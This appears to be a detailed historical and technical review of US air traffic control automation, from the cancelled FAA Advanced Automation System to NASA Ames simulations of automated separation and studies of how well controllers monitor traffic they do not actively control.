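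Costs rose as the design changed. The FAA had modified the contract 63 times by early 1991, adding about $242 million, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1991). By March 1994, the FAA was forecasting an overrun of more than $2 billion unless it fixed the programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Upgrade of Air Traffic Control System Stuck in Holding Pattern* reported that April that the first workstation site was not due to begin operating until mid-1998. IBM had originally planned to have it ready in January 1994. The newspaper held the FAA partly responsible because the agency had planned to combine more than 200 control facilities into 22, then sharply reduced that plan while IBM was building the system. By April 1994, IBM had sold the division doing the work to Loral, a defence electronics company.

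In June 1994, the FAA ended AAS in its original form. It cancelled the parts meant to replace the main en route and terminal software, and pursued a simpler replacement for the workstations. Work on the conflict probe continued separately at MITRE, the non-profit organisation that did much of the AERA research, and MITRE's probe later entered US service as the User Request Evaluation Tool.

### What the failure left unsettled

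Gary Nelson, an engineer, worked on the cost-benefit analysis of AAS and on AERA 3 at MITRE between 1984 and 1993. His memoir, *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), is a useful first-hand account, but some of it needs correcting. He writes that Congress cancelled AAS despite a favourable cost-benefit analysis. Congress had pressed the FAA hard, but two months before the end the FAA's own administrator told a congressional hearing that cancellation was an option, pending the agency's review. Nelson also describes the Congressional Budget Office as the former name of GAO, but they are separate agencies and both still exist.

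His claim about the analysis is partly right. A draft FAA study from April 1985 put the benefits of AAS and related projects at $5.69 billion and the capital costs at $2.45 billion, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. But GAO warned in 1986 that AAS as planned might not be economically justified, so the favourable result was in dispute well before the overruns. *Back To The Future*, Domogala's article for the international controllers' federation, quotes Nelson recalling that he found modernisation would not save "real budget money". This is consistent with a favourable ratio if much of the benefit was fuel and time saved by airlines and passengers.

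Nelson recalls a plan to merge about 180 terminal facilities into about 23 centres. GAO reported in 1988 that the FAA proposed to close 180 terminal facilities, which supports the first figure. Nelson adds that the FAA would have needed to keep some large facilities staffed as backups, and that controllers' pay rose with the traffic at their facility. Both would have reduced the savings from having fewer sites.

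The AERA programme was under way before the controllers' strike of August 1981, after which President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 strikers. MITRE published an operational concept for the programme in May 1979, and Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis finished their description in March 1981. These dates don't support Domogala's account of AERA 3 as partly a response to the strike, though the strike may have made automation more attractive to the government.

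Nelson has found no clear consensus among those involved about what went wrong. Many of his colleagues blamed a "big bang" approach that tried to change too much at once, but he disputes this. The plan called for gradual change, with six AERA packages and an AAS contract in three steps. But the later AAS steps needed the new workstations and their software, so a delay in the first step delayed the rest.

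The programme failed because of problems with the workstations, on which controllers would still have made the decisions. The FAA never ran AERA 3 at full scale, so nobody learned whether controllers would have noticed its mistakes or coped when it stopped. AERA therefore does not prove that controllers cannot supervise automation, although people sometimes cite it as proof, and its cancellation does not show that AERA 3 would have worked if the FAA had managed the purchase better. The inadequate test facilities and late test software are evidence that the FAA underestimated the engineering, but they reveal little about the controllers who would have used the system.

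Domogala also quotes Nelson as saying that his greatest regret is the break in research on the human role in managing risk. Three years after the cancellation, the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) re-examined the out-of-the-loop problem, after members of a House subcommittee suggested a study. NASA later returned to the idea of automated separation, this time in simulations with controllers.

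## Laboratory experiments: controlling traffic compared with watching it

In 1995, a committee of RTCA, a US aviation standards body, set out a plan called free flight, in which aircraft would leave the fixed airways and fly direct. In its most advanced form, pilots would also change course or altitude without asking, and controllers would step in only if two aircraft were getting too close. Controllers would have supervised pilots, rather than software as under AERA. Researchers therefore needed to know whether a controller who only watches traffic still notices conflicts.

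### Detecting conflicts without giving clearances

Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published the most direct test in 2001. They had 18 controllers work simulated traffic under free-flight procedures and compared active control with passive monitoring, both in moderate and in high traffic. They recorded how accurately and how early the controllers detected potential conflicts, and how they accepted aircraft and handed them off. They also measured mental workload and memory for aircraft positions.

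Passive monitoring made the controllers worse at detecting conflicts, and so did high traffic. A real sector where controllers monitor passively would probably have both problems, since the purpose of automating it is to handle more traffic.

Worse detection by the controller doesn't necessarily make the whole system less safe, because under free flight the pilots have to miss the conflict first. If, to use invented numbers, flight crews fail to deal with one conflict in 1,000 and a passive controller catches only 70 percent of those, three conflicts in 10,000 would get past both. An active controller working without the crews' help would have to miss fewer than three in 10,000 to do better. But this calculation assumes that the controller's misses are unrelated to the crews'. If the conflicts that crews miss are also the hardest to see on radar, the controller will catch less than 70 percent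 of them.

Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that future designs leave authority for separation with the controller. Their result is a good argument for keeping controllers involved, but formal authority alone might not keep them involved. Under NASA's 2012 design, for example, a controller could hold a veto over the software and still spend most of a shift watching.

### Workload and the controller's picture

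Two FAA experiments looked at what happens to the controller's mental picture of the traffic. Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, gave ten controllers from the Jacksonville centre a simulated sector of that centre's airspace and four sets of rules:

- **Current practice.** Aircraft followed the airways, and pilots needed a clearance to deviate.
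- **Direct routes.** Aircraft flew straight towards their destinations, but pilots still needed a clearance to deviate.
- **Deviations with notice.** Pilots turned or climbed when they wanted and told the controller as they did so.
- **Deviations without notice.** Pilots turned or climbed when they wanted and explained themselves only if the controller asked.

Each run had storms and turbulence, which gave the pilots reasons to deviate. The researchers froze the simulation and blanked the screen four times in each run. Each time, the controllers filled in an empty map with the aircraft they remembered and answered questions about them.

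When pilots could deviate freely, with or without notice, the controllers placed fewer aircraft correctly than under current practice. Under all three free-flight rules, they were worse at saying which sector an aircraft would enter next. Their memory for altitude, speed and heading did not change significantly. The report's summary also lists a significant loss in knowledge of which aircraft had received their clearances, were following them or had completed them, but in the detailed results these differences were just short of significance.

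Thirteen losses of separation occurred in 80 runs. Seven were in the 20 runs where pilots deviated without notice, and six were in the other 60. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The simulated pilots followed scripts that told them when to deviate, and Endsley and colleagues did not test whether real crews with cockpit traffic displays would have kept themselves apart.

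Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, removed the controller's work without making the traffic erratic. They taught 16 controllers from 12 centres an invented sector. Each controller then controlled traffic in two half-hour scenarios and only monitored it in two others, which were recordings of traffic that an expert had controlled. An aircraft entered the sector about every minute in the busy scenarios and about every two minutes in the quiet ones. During each scenario, an experimenter telephoned with questions such as which of two aircraft was higher. The display stayed on, so the controllers could always look up the answer, and the researchers measured how long they took to respond.

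Controllers monitoring busy traffic took about twice as long to answer questions about the present situation as they did in the other three conditions. They answered questions about the future equally fast in all four. At the end of each scenario, they correctly matched a larger share of aircraft labels to screen positions if they had been controlling the traffic. Willems and Truitt did not compare how well the controllers detected conflicts, so their experiment supports Metzger and Parasuraman's only indirectly.

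The two FAA experiments produced conflicting results on workload. In questionnaires after each run, controllers in the Jacksonville study reported more workload under all three free-flight rules, although the ratings they gave every five minutes did not differ significantly. Willems and Truitt's controllers reported less workload when monitoring. Their ratings stayed level over the half hour when monitoring but rose slowly under active control.

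The controllers' tasks probably explain the difference. Those watching recorded traffic had almost nothing to do, and their instructions were deliberately vague. The Jacksonville controllers still had to prevent losses of separation. Under free flight they made about as many radio transmissions, keyboard entries, and altitude and heading changes as under current practice, but the traffic was harder to predict. Their workload rose even with direct routes, when they kept all their authority, so at least part of the increase came from losing the familiar pattern of airways. Endsley and colleagues also considered unpredictable traffic the simplest explanation for both the extra workload and the poorer awareness.

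Both groups of controllers were poor judges of their own decline. The Jacksonville controllers rated their performance about the same under every set of rules, while supervisors watching them rated it lower when pilots could deviate freely. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). In the other experiment, controllers thought they were as aware of the traffic when monitoring as when controlling it, but the tests showed they were less aware when monitoring. Controllers who don't notice that they are losing track of the traffic have no reason to ask for help or look more carefully.

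### Why watching makes conflicts harder to find

A sector with n aircraft contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. Eighteen aircraft make 153 pairs and 22 make 231, so 22 percent more aircraft means 51 percent more pairs. Controllers can dismiss most pairs at a glance, for instance when the aircraft are at different altitudes. But they can only forget about a dismissed pair if they know neither aircraft will change altitude.

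Active controllers know which aircraft will stay at their current altitudes because they assign those altitudes. If a controller has just moved one of two converging airliners down to 33,000 feet, they know why it is there and that it will stay until they clear it to climb. A controller who is only watching knows neither, and the aircraft might climb back at any moment. They have to keep rechecking pairs that an active controller could ignore, so monitoring can be demanding even for someone who hardly touches the keyboard.

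Giving instructions also seems to help people remember. *The Effect of Active and Passive Control* (Rantanen, 1993) reviews experiments from 1963 in which people made mistakes when keeping track of the changing properties of only two or three objects. Controllers manage far more aircraft, and one suggested reason is that they generate much of the information themselves by handling the flights. For example, a controller who issues a descent chooses the altitude and says it aloud, while an observer only sees a number change on the screen.

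However, Willems and Truitt cite studies in which taking away controllers' paper flight strips gave them less to do and could maintain or even improve their thinking. Some of a controller's physical tasks can therefore probably be removed without harm. Planning the traffic may matter most. Endsley and colleagues link the out-of-the-loop problem to the change to monitoring, in which controllers watch a traffic scenario instead of creating their own plan for it.

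The eye movements that Willems and Truitt recorded fit this explanation. In busy traffic, controllers shifted their gaze between kinds of objects on the radar screen in a less predictable order when they were controlling than when they were monitoring. They may have looked wherever their plans required when controlling and followed a routine when monitoring. However, the overall number and length of their glances did not differ reliably, so the eye data are only suggestive.

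People who monitor traffic must also stay alert when little is happening. Research on this ability, called vigilance, suggests that performance falls because people can't keep up the effort of sustained attention. In many radar and sonar studies, performance declined only after a long time, such as two hours, although some studies found a decline sooner. A half-hour experiment could therefore easily underestimate the problem for a controller on a normal shift.

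A monitoring controller who notices a possible conflict still has to decide whether to act. Acting early may disrupt a solution that the pilots or the software are already working on, but waiting leaves less time to solve the conflict. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this the dilemma of management by exception and studied it with controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers. Active controllers don't face it in the same form, because no one else is trying to solve the conflict.

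### Taking detection away from the controller

Free flight took both conflict detection and conflict resolution away from the controller. In 2015, NASA ran two experiments that studied these tasks separately, each with one controller per sector. The March experiment focused on conflict detection and varied how much of the surrounding work the software did. Mercer, Gabets and colleagues report in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* that workload rose with less automation and with more traffic.

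The May experiment focused on resolving conflicts. Eight retired FAA en route controllers, with an average of about 25 years' experience, each worked 20 runs over several days. The runs lasted 20 or 60 minutes and covered five ways of dividing the tasks. The sector held up to 18 aircraft at current traffic levels and up to 22 at 1.2 times those levels.

In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues compared two of the five arrangements. In one, controllers found and resolved conflicts much as they do today, and made a keyboard entry whenever they believed two aircraft were in conflict. In the other, the software hid all the traffic until its conflict probe found a conflict. The whole display then appeared with the two aircraft highlighted, the controller resolved the conflict, and the screen went blank again. The researchers expected controllers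 to take longer to find a solution this way because they would not already know the surrounding traffic.

| | Software detects, controller resolves | Controller detects and resolves |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance within 30 seconds of detection, all runs | 49% | 59% |
| Clearance within 30 seconds of detection, 60-minute runs | 51% | 53% |
| Average time from detection to clearance, 60-minute runs | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
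| Workload from 1 to 6, at current and at 1.2 times traffic, 60-minute runs | 1.7 and 2.1 | 2.5 and 3.1 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly, at current and at 1.2 times traffic, 60-minute runs | 74.5% and 70.3% | 77.8% and 74.3% |
| Average time to answer an awareness question, 60-minute runs | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

Across all the runs, controllers who had found the conflict themselves were more likely to issue a clearance within 30 seconds. The gap was similar at both traffic levels and appeared for aircraft in level flight and for those climbing or descending. Mercer and colleagues concluded that detecting a conflict helps a controller resolve it quickly.

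The longer runs make this conclusion doubtful. The overall advantage almost disappeared in them, although a gap of ten percentage points remained in the heavier traffic. The controllers who had not detected the conflict were actually faster on average. That difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.088), although Mercer and colleagues discuss it as if it were. They suggest that fatigue slowed the controllers who had more to do.

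The response times are also hard to compare, because controllers who found the conflict themselves had a head start. Their timing began at the keyboard entry, after they had noticed both aircraft and worked out that the two would come too close. For controllers with a blank screen, timing began when the traffic appeared, sometimes with overlapping labels that had to be moved before they could be read. The measure also leaves out conflicts that a controller never noticed, because these had no detection time.

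The two conditions differed more clearly in how much time remained before the predicted loss of separation when controllers issued clearances. When the software detected conflicts, controllers usually acted soon after the screen came on and issued very few clearances with less than 200 seconds left, whereas they issued many that late when they had to detect conflicts themselves. Late clearances need sharper turns, as with the two converging airliners, so by this measure automatic detection gave the aircraft more margin.

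But some of the late clearances were deliberate. In screen recordings, controllers who detected conflicts themselves fitted each resolution into a larger plan, and sometimes waited so that one clearance would make the next ones work better. With the blank screen, controllers tended to "see and fix", dealing with the highlighted pair and perhaps learning only enough about the other traffic to do it safely. Two controllers could therefore resolve the same conflict successfully but have very different knowledge of what would happen next in the sector.

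Mercer and colleagues think the blank screen may have encouraged controllers to use more of the simpler manoeuvres, and that a normal conflict probe with a permanent display might not. When a controller resolved a conflict by turning an aircraft off its route, the traffic disappeared from the display, although the aircraft still needed another instruction to bring it back. Controllers could turn the display on again by hand, but a few found this cumbersome. A change of altitude needed less attention afterwards.

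The effect on awareness was small. Controllers answered about as many questions correctly in both arrangements, but took about one second longer to answer when the software detected conflicts. The difference was statistically significant, but it would hardly matter with several minutes left to resolve a conflict. Their lower workload is unsurprising, since they often had nothing to look at, and it is weak evidence about the workload of someone who must watch a full screen for hours.

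### Support that the experiments left out

These experiments are good at isolating the effect of taking a task away from one controller. In the FAA and NASA studies, each controller worked under every arrangement, so differences in skill between controllers can't explain the results. But in a busy sector, the radar associate may notice a conflict that the radar controller has missed. The associate would help less if both were only watching and each relied on the other to notice.

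Alerts might also help. The Jacksonville controllers had no new tools for predicting conflicts, and the NASA controllers had a conflict probe but no trial-planning tool to show whether a resolution would cause new conflicts. Endsley and colleagues expected better displays to solve much of the problem, for example by using data link to show pilots' intentions. They were more cautious about alarms, because controllers may ignore an alarm that is often wrong and stop looking for conflicts themselves if it is nearly always right.

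The controllers also had little time to adapt. In Jacksonville they practised for an hour under each set of rules, after careers spent controlling traffic in the ordinary way. Even so, some began asking pilots about their intentions as soon as an aircraft entered the sector. With months of training, controllers might find better ways to monitor, but they might also lose some of the skill they need to take over.

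None of these comparisons included software that chose the resolutions and sent them to the aircraft. Such software could make traffic easier to follow than free flight did, because it can display each manoeuvre before the aircraft begins it. It could also fail in ways that pilots don't, and later experiments with unreliable automation examined such failures. NASA's 2012 experiment had already tested software that resolved conflicts itself across several sectors, and its results appear at first to contradict the laboratory findings.

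## NASA Ames simulations, 2007 to 2010: automated separation at two and three times the traffic

The 2012 experiment followed a series of simulations that NASA's Ames Research Center in California ran between 2007 and 2010. Researchers gave participants up to three times the usual traffic and varying amounts of automation, to see when they could no longer cope and whether software could take over. The simulations tested the Advanced Airspace Concept, a design that Heinz Erzberger of Ames first published in 2001.

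### The Advanced Airspace Concept

Erzberger's design moves conflict detection and most conflict resolution from the controller to computers on the ground. Both algorithms in the 2012 experiment, Auto-Resolver and TSAFE (the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment), come from this design. Urgent conflicts need a separate algorithm because pilots take time to receive, review and load a complete new route before the aircraft turns.

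Homola (2008), in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, describes how Auto-Resolver searches for a route:

1. It identifies the type of conflict, chooses which aircraft to move and lists possible manoeuvres in order of preference.
2. It sketches a simplified path for each manoeuvre.
3. It turns the first sketch into a full trajectory, allowing for atmospheric conditions, the aircraft's performance and operating procedures. If the aircraft couldn't fly it, the software moves to the next sketch.
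4. It checks the trajectory against other traffic. If the manoeuvre would fail to resolve the conflict or would create another, the software goes back to the list.

The 2007 version tried turns first. It placed one waypoint to the side of the original route and another where the aircraft would rejoin it, and looked for the shortest detour. If no turn worked, it tried climbs and then descents in steps of 1,000 feet, and later returned the aircraft to its old altitude. It ignored the direction of flight when choosing altitudes, so for the two airliners converging at 35,000 feet, it would have tried 36,000 feet if no turn worked.

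TSAFE only computes a new heading for one or both aircraft, which should keep them clear of traffic for a few minutes. In an example from Prevot and colleagues, an airliner unexpectedly began to descend across the paths of two others, and TSAFE's solution was to turn it and one of the others to the left. After such a turn, an aircraft no longer has a planned route to its destination, and in 2010 the controller had to build one. Until then, the software predicted the aircraft's path less reliably, which made new conflicts harder to detect.

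### August 2007: from manual planning to full automation

The first study tested Auto-Resolver with nine participants. Four were retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience, four were pilots who had recently graduated from a university aviation programme, and one was a student preparing to apply for controller training. Each participant worked two sectors at once in 30-minute runs. Together the sectors held about 30 aircraft at current traffic levels, 60 at twice those levels and 90 at three times.

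Since possible conflicts multiply faster than aircraft, the researchers started with eight conflicts at current traffic and scaled them by the square of the traffic multiple, m:

conflicts per run = 8 × m²

This gave targets of 32 conflicts at twice the traffic (one every 56 seconds) and 72 at three times the traffic (one every 25 seconds). After late changes to the simulated winds and routes, the two scenarios at three times the traffic contained 61 and 73 conflicts.

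Homola compared three ways of resolving these conflicts:

- **Manual.** The participant drew a new route or chose a new altitude, and a planning tool showed whether it was free of conflicts.
- **Interactive.** The participant could also ask Auto-Resolver for a solution, then accept, change or reject it.
- **Fully automated.** Auto-Resolver resolved the conflicts with no participant involved.

Even the manual mode was far easier than a controller's real job. Software found every conflict, and the researchers told participants to trust it completely. Participants had no handoffs to make and could send every clearance by data link.

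At twice the traffic, the Ames team judged the interactive mode very manageable and the manual mode somewhat manageable. At three times the traffic, participants could not keep up in the manual mode, and many losses of separation followed. Participants faced this condition 18 times in total and withdrew from the run four times. The interactive mode was still somewhat manageable, but the team thought it would fail the "spill your coffee" test, presumably because a participant who was distracted for a moment would never catch up.

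Auto-Resolver reduced average and peak workload, and participants generally found its solutions acceptable. Homola found that automation improved safety and efficiency mainly at the higher traffic levels.

The fully automated runs measured only the algorithm, because nobody supervised it as a controller would. These runs could not show whether a person would notice a bad resolution or take over successfully. Five of the nine participants had never been controllers, so professionals might have coped slightly better with the manual mode. But with a new conflict every 25 seconds, even an expert would have had less time for each conflict than the 36 seconds the FAA's old formula allowed for each aircraft.

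### Mixing automated and hand-controlled aircraft

Software that sends clearances by data link cannot direct aircraft without data link. US planners had suggested keeping such aircraft out of highly automated airspace. In *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues tested whether a controller could manage these aircraft while software handled the rest.

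Two controllers and two operations supervisors, with an average of 20 years' experience, each worked one sector at a time for 45 minutes. During each run, the number of aircraft without data link (unequipped aircraft) was meant to rise steadily from about 5 to 20, while the number with data link stayed at about 0, 15, 30 or 45. Software resolved conflicts between aircraft with data link, and the controller resolved all the others, normally by moving the unequipped aircraft. If the controller was overloaded, a researcher acting as supervisor could refuse entry to more unequipped aircraft.

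The table gives averages for two sectors. The first figure is for a sector in the Kansas City area, where about 90 percent of flights were level, and the second is for one in the Indianapolis area, where about 80 percent were.

| | No automated aircraft | 15 automated | 30 automated | 45 automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between an automated and a hand-controlled aircraft | 0 and 0 | 14 and 14 | 22 and 26 | 31 and 45 |
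| Conflicts between two hand-controlled aircraft | 11 and 7 | 10 and 7 | 11 and 7 | 10 and 7 |
| Losses of separation per run | 0 and 0 | 0.75 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 and 2 |
| Hand-controlled aircraft considered safe to manage | 17 and 17 | 16 and 15 | 13 and 11 | 10 and 9 |

The automated aircraft still made work for the controller, because they kept coming into conflict with the hand-controlled ones. They also filled airspace that the controller could otherwise have used to resolve conflicts. Participants and supervisors estimated that 45 automated aircraft reduced the number of others a controller could safely manage by seven or eight, or about one for every six automated aircraft. The sector could still hold about 55 aircraft in total, instead of 17.

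Those estimates assumed that most aircraft were flying level and on their planned routes. In discussions afterwards, participants said they could safely manage at most three aircraft that were climbing, descending or off their planned routes if they had to watch the separation themselves. The software predicted the paths of such flights less reliably, so controllers had to monitor them closely.

Workload rose with the number of automated aircraft. In the Kansas City sector, it climbed quickly after about 30 minutes until the sector became unworkable. Supervisors turned no aircraft away in runs without automated aircraft, but with 45 they began refusing entry as early as the 22nd minute. The losses of separation happened despite these refusals, and the counts include only losses involving a hand-controlled aircraft. Kopardekar and colleagues saw a substantial increase in risk between 30 and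 45 automated aircraft, though the exact threshold is uncertain because there were only four participants. They described traffic with 15 automated aircraft as free of losses, but their figures show an average of 0.75 per run in one sector.

Controllers also relied more on Auto-Resolver in heavier traffic. With 15 automated aircraft, they often resolved conflicts in their own way and saved Auto-Resolver for difficult ones. With 30 or 45, they used it frequently for all kinds of conflict, partly because they had no time to look for the best solution themselves, although they had the same authority to reject its proposals.

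The participants nevertheless accepted the arrangement. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave average ratings of at least 5 for relying on the automation, having aircraft they did not control in the sector, and managing their own aircraft among these.

The runs without any automated aircraft may be the most relevant to current tools. Controllers had software to detect conflicts and propose resolutions, but they still had to give every clearance by voice and do the routine work for every flight. Kopardekar and colleagues concluded that such software allowed at most a few more aircraft per sector. Capacity increased substantially only when software also took over communication and routine tasks.

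### Early 2010: three hours with storms and arrival times

The Ames team also simulated off-nominal events and, with NASA's Langley centre, compared ground automation with self-separation, as Wing, Prevot and colleagues describe in *Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen*. The team ran its own largest test of normal operations in early 2010. It ran four three-hour scenarios on consecutive afternoons to observe boredom, fatigue and shift changes, which short runs tend to miss.

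*Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) reports that 15 active and recently retired controllers and supervisors took part, but its staffing details add up to 13. Each of the eight sectors had one controller at a time, working one-hour shifts with half-hour breaks between them. The normal limit was 18 aircraft per sector, but the sectors held an average of 19 to 29, depending on the hour and the scenario, and the busiest peaked at 62.

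All the aircraft had data link, and the software did much the same work as in the most automated version of the 2012 design. Controllers resolved the conflicts that Auto-Resolver could not, steered aircraft around storms, adjusted flights to meet scheduled arrival times and built new routes for aircraft that TSAFE had turned.

The researchers arranged the traffic so that 1,450 losses of separation would occur if nobody intervened. Software and controllers prevented about 97 percent of them, but 42 occurred in 12 hours. In 34 of these, the aircraft came within 4.5 nautical miles of each other. The count was lenient because it included only aircraft that were within 5 miles and 800 feet of each other for at least 12 seconds. The real vertical minimum is at least 1,000 feet.

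For comparison, Homola reports that US controllers made 681 of the more serious kinds of separation error in 2005, fewer than two a day. The two rates are not directly comparable because the simulation deliberately packed in conflicts and used a different definition. But the gap is so large that the automation was clearly not ready to take over separation from controllers at these traffic levels.

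The researchers reviewed recordings of every loss and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause | Share of the 42 losses |
|---|---|
| Late detection or none | 64% |
| A new conflict after a TSAFE turn | 24% |
| Shortcomings in planned routes or resolutions | 19% |
| Overlapping resolutions by controller and software | 12% |
| Controller error | 12% |
| Mistake by a simulated pilot | 5% |

In 33 of the 42 losses of separation, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending. Most of the losses happened in two sectors with traffic to and from the airports at St Louis and Louisville. Prevot and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the automation rather than the people. That is a fair reading of the causes, but the design also reduced the number of errors attributed to controllers, because they were not responsible for finding conflicts and missing one did not count as their mistake.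 In an ordinary sector, a controller might have caught some of the conflicts that the software missed or found too late.

Fatigue may have contributed. Of the 42 losses, 20 occurred in the third hour and 12 in the second, although average traffic was about the same. Thirty-one percent of all losses, including some of these, occurred in the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's shift, but those 13 minutes are 22 percent of an hour. With so few losses, chance could explain both patterns.

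Workload depended little on the number of aircraft. In the Kansas City sectors, the first hours of two busy runs had almost the same traffic, but controllers rated their mental workload at an average of 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7 in the hour with storms and 3.67 in the hour without. Workload was also higher when more arrivals had to meet scheduled times. After the quietest periods, controllers called the work "dull and boring" and said they never had to step in. Automation had therefore removed the old limit on capacity, but it could leave controllers with very little to do in one hour and too much in another.

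Controllers also rerouted aircraft around storms by hand. In the lighter scenario with growing storms, aircraft spent 144 minutes in bad weather, compared with 502 without rerouting. In the heavier one, they spent 325 minutes there, compared with 664 without rerouting. The controllers' forecast assumed storms would stay the same size, so a route that looked clear could take an aircraft into a storm minutes later. Controllers did much better at meeting arrival times, delivering flights an average of 6 to 8 seconds late.

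Homola, Martin and colleagues report in *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment* that participants rated the acceptability of their role at 4.33 out of 5. But when participants rated the operation after each period of work, they judged it uncontrollable in about 25 percent of the third-hour ratings, up from about 16 percent earlier. They apparently liked the division of work in principle, even though they found that it sometimes failed.

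After the third hour of each run, the researchers asked which tasks should be shifted between controllers and the automation. Of the 17 responses that listed tasks for controllers to take back, 13 included approving climbs and descents, and eight included resolving short-term conflicts. The automation had performed worst in these areas. Of the 13 responses that listed tasks to automate, 12 included putting aircraft back on their routes after a TSAFE turn, and nine included rerouting for storms and arrival times.

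The Ames team began adding software to return aircraft to their routes and to avoid storms. It also built a menu that shows controllers which altitudes are free of conflicts, so that they can act faster when time is short. None of these three changes required the controller to approve climbs and descents. Prevot and colleagues expected improvements to the technology and procedures to eliminate most of the losses, but had not yet tested this.

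## NASA's 2012 experiment: four stages from manual to automated control

In August 2012, the Ames team tested a revised version of its automated system and a staged transition to it from manual control. Airlines would probably fit data link to their aircraft gradually, so for some years controllers would have only some of the new tools, and only some aircraft could use them. The experiment therefore included two intermediate stages between near-manual control and automated separation.

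### The four stages

Seven FAA front-line managers took part, six current and one recently retired. Five acted as radar controllers, each handling one of five adjoining sectors above 33,000 feet in the Cleveland centre's airspace, and two acted as supervisors. Retired controllers stood by as radar associates, and the supervisors decided when to bring them in. Each stage took two days, with training on the first day and six 40-minute runs on the second.

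Some of the simulated aircraft kept themselves separated from other aircraft (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2013, *Pilot and Controller Evaluations of Separation Function Allocation in Air Traffic Management*), but they did not affect the ground system's performance.

The stages take their names from NextGen, the US programme for modernising air traffic control.

| | First stage (Baseline) | Second stage (Minimum NextGen) | Third stage (Moderate NextGen) | Fourth stage (Maximum NextGen) |
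|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with data link | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Traffic threshold per sector | 18 aircraft | 22 aircraft | 27 aircraft | 36 aircraft |
| Main tools | Conflict probe | Also trial planning, and the time left before each conflict shown beside the aircraft | Also Auto-Resolver on request, and TSAFE headings as advice | Auto-Resolver and TSAFE can act without approval |
| Handoffs and frequency changes | Controller | Software for aircraft with data link, otherwise controller | Software for aircraft with data link, otherwise controller | Software |
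| Route and altitude changes | Controller, by voice | Controller, by voice | Controller, by voice or data link | Software by data link, or controller |
| Responsibility for separation | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller and software jointly |

In the second and third stages, aircraft with data link could climb to their cruising altitude and start their descent without asking the controller, unless told otherwise. Their labels on the controller's display stayed small and grey until they came within 150 nautical miles of their destination or the software predicted a conflict. This encouraged controllers to pay less attention to these aircraft, although they were still responsible for separating them.

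The team raised traffic at each stage because it worried that controllers would otherwise have too little work to test the tools properly, as Mercer, Gomez and colleagues explain in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*. The team also ran the stages in the same order for everyone, because participants in rehearsals had struggled to keep track of how the stages differed.

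### What the software could do in the fourth stage

The software handled conflicts as in the example of the two airliners converging at 35,000 feet. Auto-Resolver sent solutions without approval within its limits of 90 seconds, 60 degrees, 2,200 feet and 50 knots, and referred other conflicts to the controller. TSAFE sent its headings automatically once two minutes remained. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) gives the limit on speed changes as 200 knots, but the difference probably matters little because speed changes were rare.

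In 2012, the software also sent the aircraft a route back to its original path after a TSAFE turn. Controllers had built these return routes by hand in 2010.

Participants in earlier simulations had wanted more control over the automation, so the team added an "NU" ("no uplinks") command that stopped the software from sending conflict resolutions to a chosen aircraft. The block lasted until the controller lifted it or handed the aircraft to the next sector.

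The accountability rule excused controllers when the software failed to detect a conflict or to issue an alert or TSAFE advisory, but a controller who took over a conflict was responsible for it until they returned both aircraft to the automation. In a real control room, the rule could discourage controllers from stepping in, because they would become responsible for a conflict they might otherwise have been excused for.

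### The third stage had the most losses of separation

The software detected 2,323 conflicts, and 25 became losses of separation under the same lenient definition as in 2010. Fifteen of the 25 occurred in the third stage.

| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Fourth stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 390 | 486 | 727 | 720 |
| Losses of separation | 2 | 6 | 15 | 2 |
| Losses per 100 conflicts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
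| Average workload during runs, from 1 to 6 | Nearly 3 | Nearly 3 | Nearly 3 | Just under 2 |
| Self-rated awareness, from −5 to 13 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 10.9 |

The third and fourth stages had almost the same number of conflicts, but one had 15 losses of separation and the other had two. If every conflict had been equally likely to end in a loss, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Controllers lost separation more often in the third stage than in the second, but they also had many more conflicts to deal with, and chance could easily explain the difference in losses per conflict.

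Controllers' opinions followed a similar pattern. Their acceptance of the operation averaged 6.75 out of 10 in the third stage and between 8.75 and 9 in the others. They rated the operation unsafe in 40 percent of the third-stage scores. In the fourth stage, they had twice the traffic of the first, but none ever rated their workload above 3. The awareness scores are less informative, because controllers rated their own awareness and the scores rose automatically when the work demanded less attention.

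The safety counts also depend on what the researchers chose to exclude. Gomez, Martin and colleagues (2013) report in *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools* that the team recorded 48 losses and discounted 23 as artifacts of the simulation. Cabrall and colleagues also blame the simulation for the fourth stage's two remaining losses. In one, a simulated pilot did not hold the assigned altitude. In the other, the scenario placed two departing aircraft too close together for anyone to separate them before they entered the test sectors. The scenario error is a good reason to discount the second loss, but real pilots also make mistakes, and a safe system has to cope with them.

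The fourth stage still had about a quarter as many losses of separation per sector per hour as the 2010 simulation. But its runs were much shorter, and nearly half of the losses in 2010 occurred in the third hour of a run.

### Did controllers create conflicts for themselves?

The third stage had a quarter fewer aircraft than the fourth but slightly more conflicts. Mercer and colleagues suggested that controllers had created some of these conflicts themselves by moving one aircraft out of the way of a second and into the path of a third. They said this needed further analysis.

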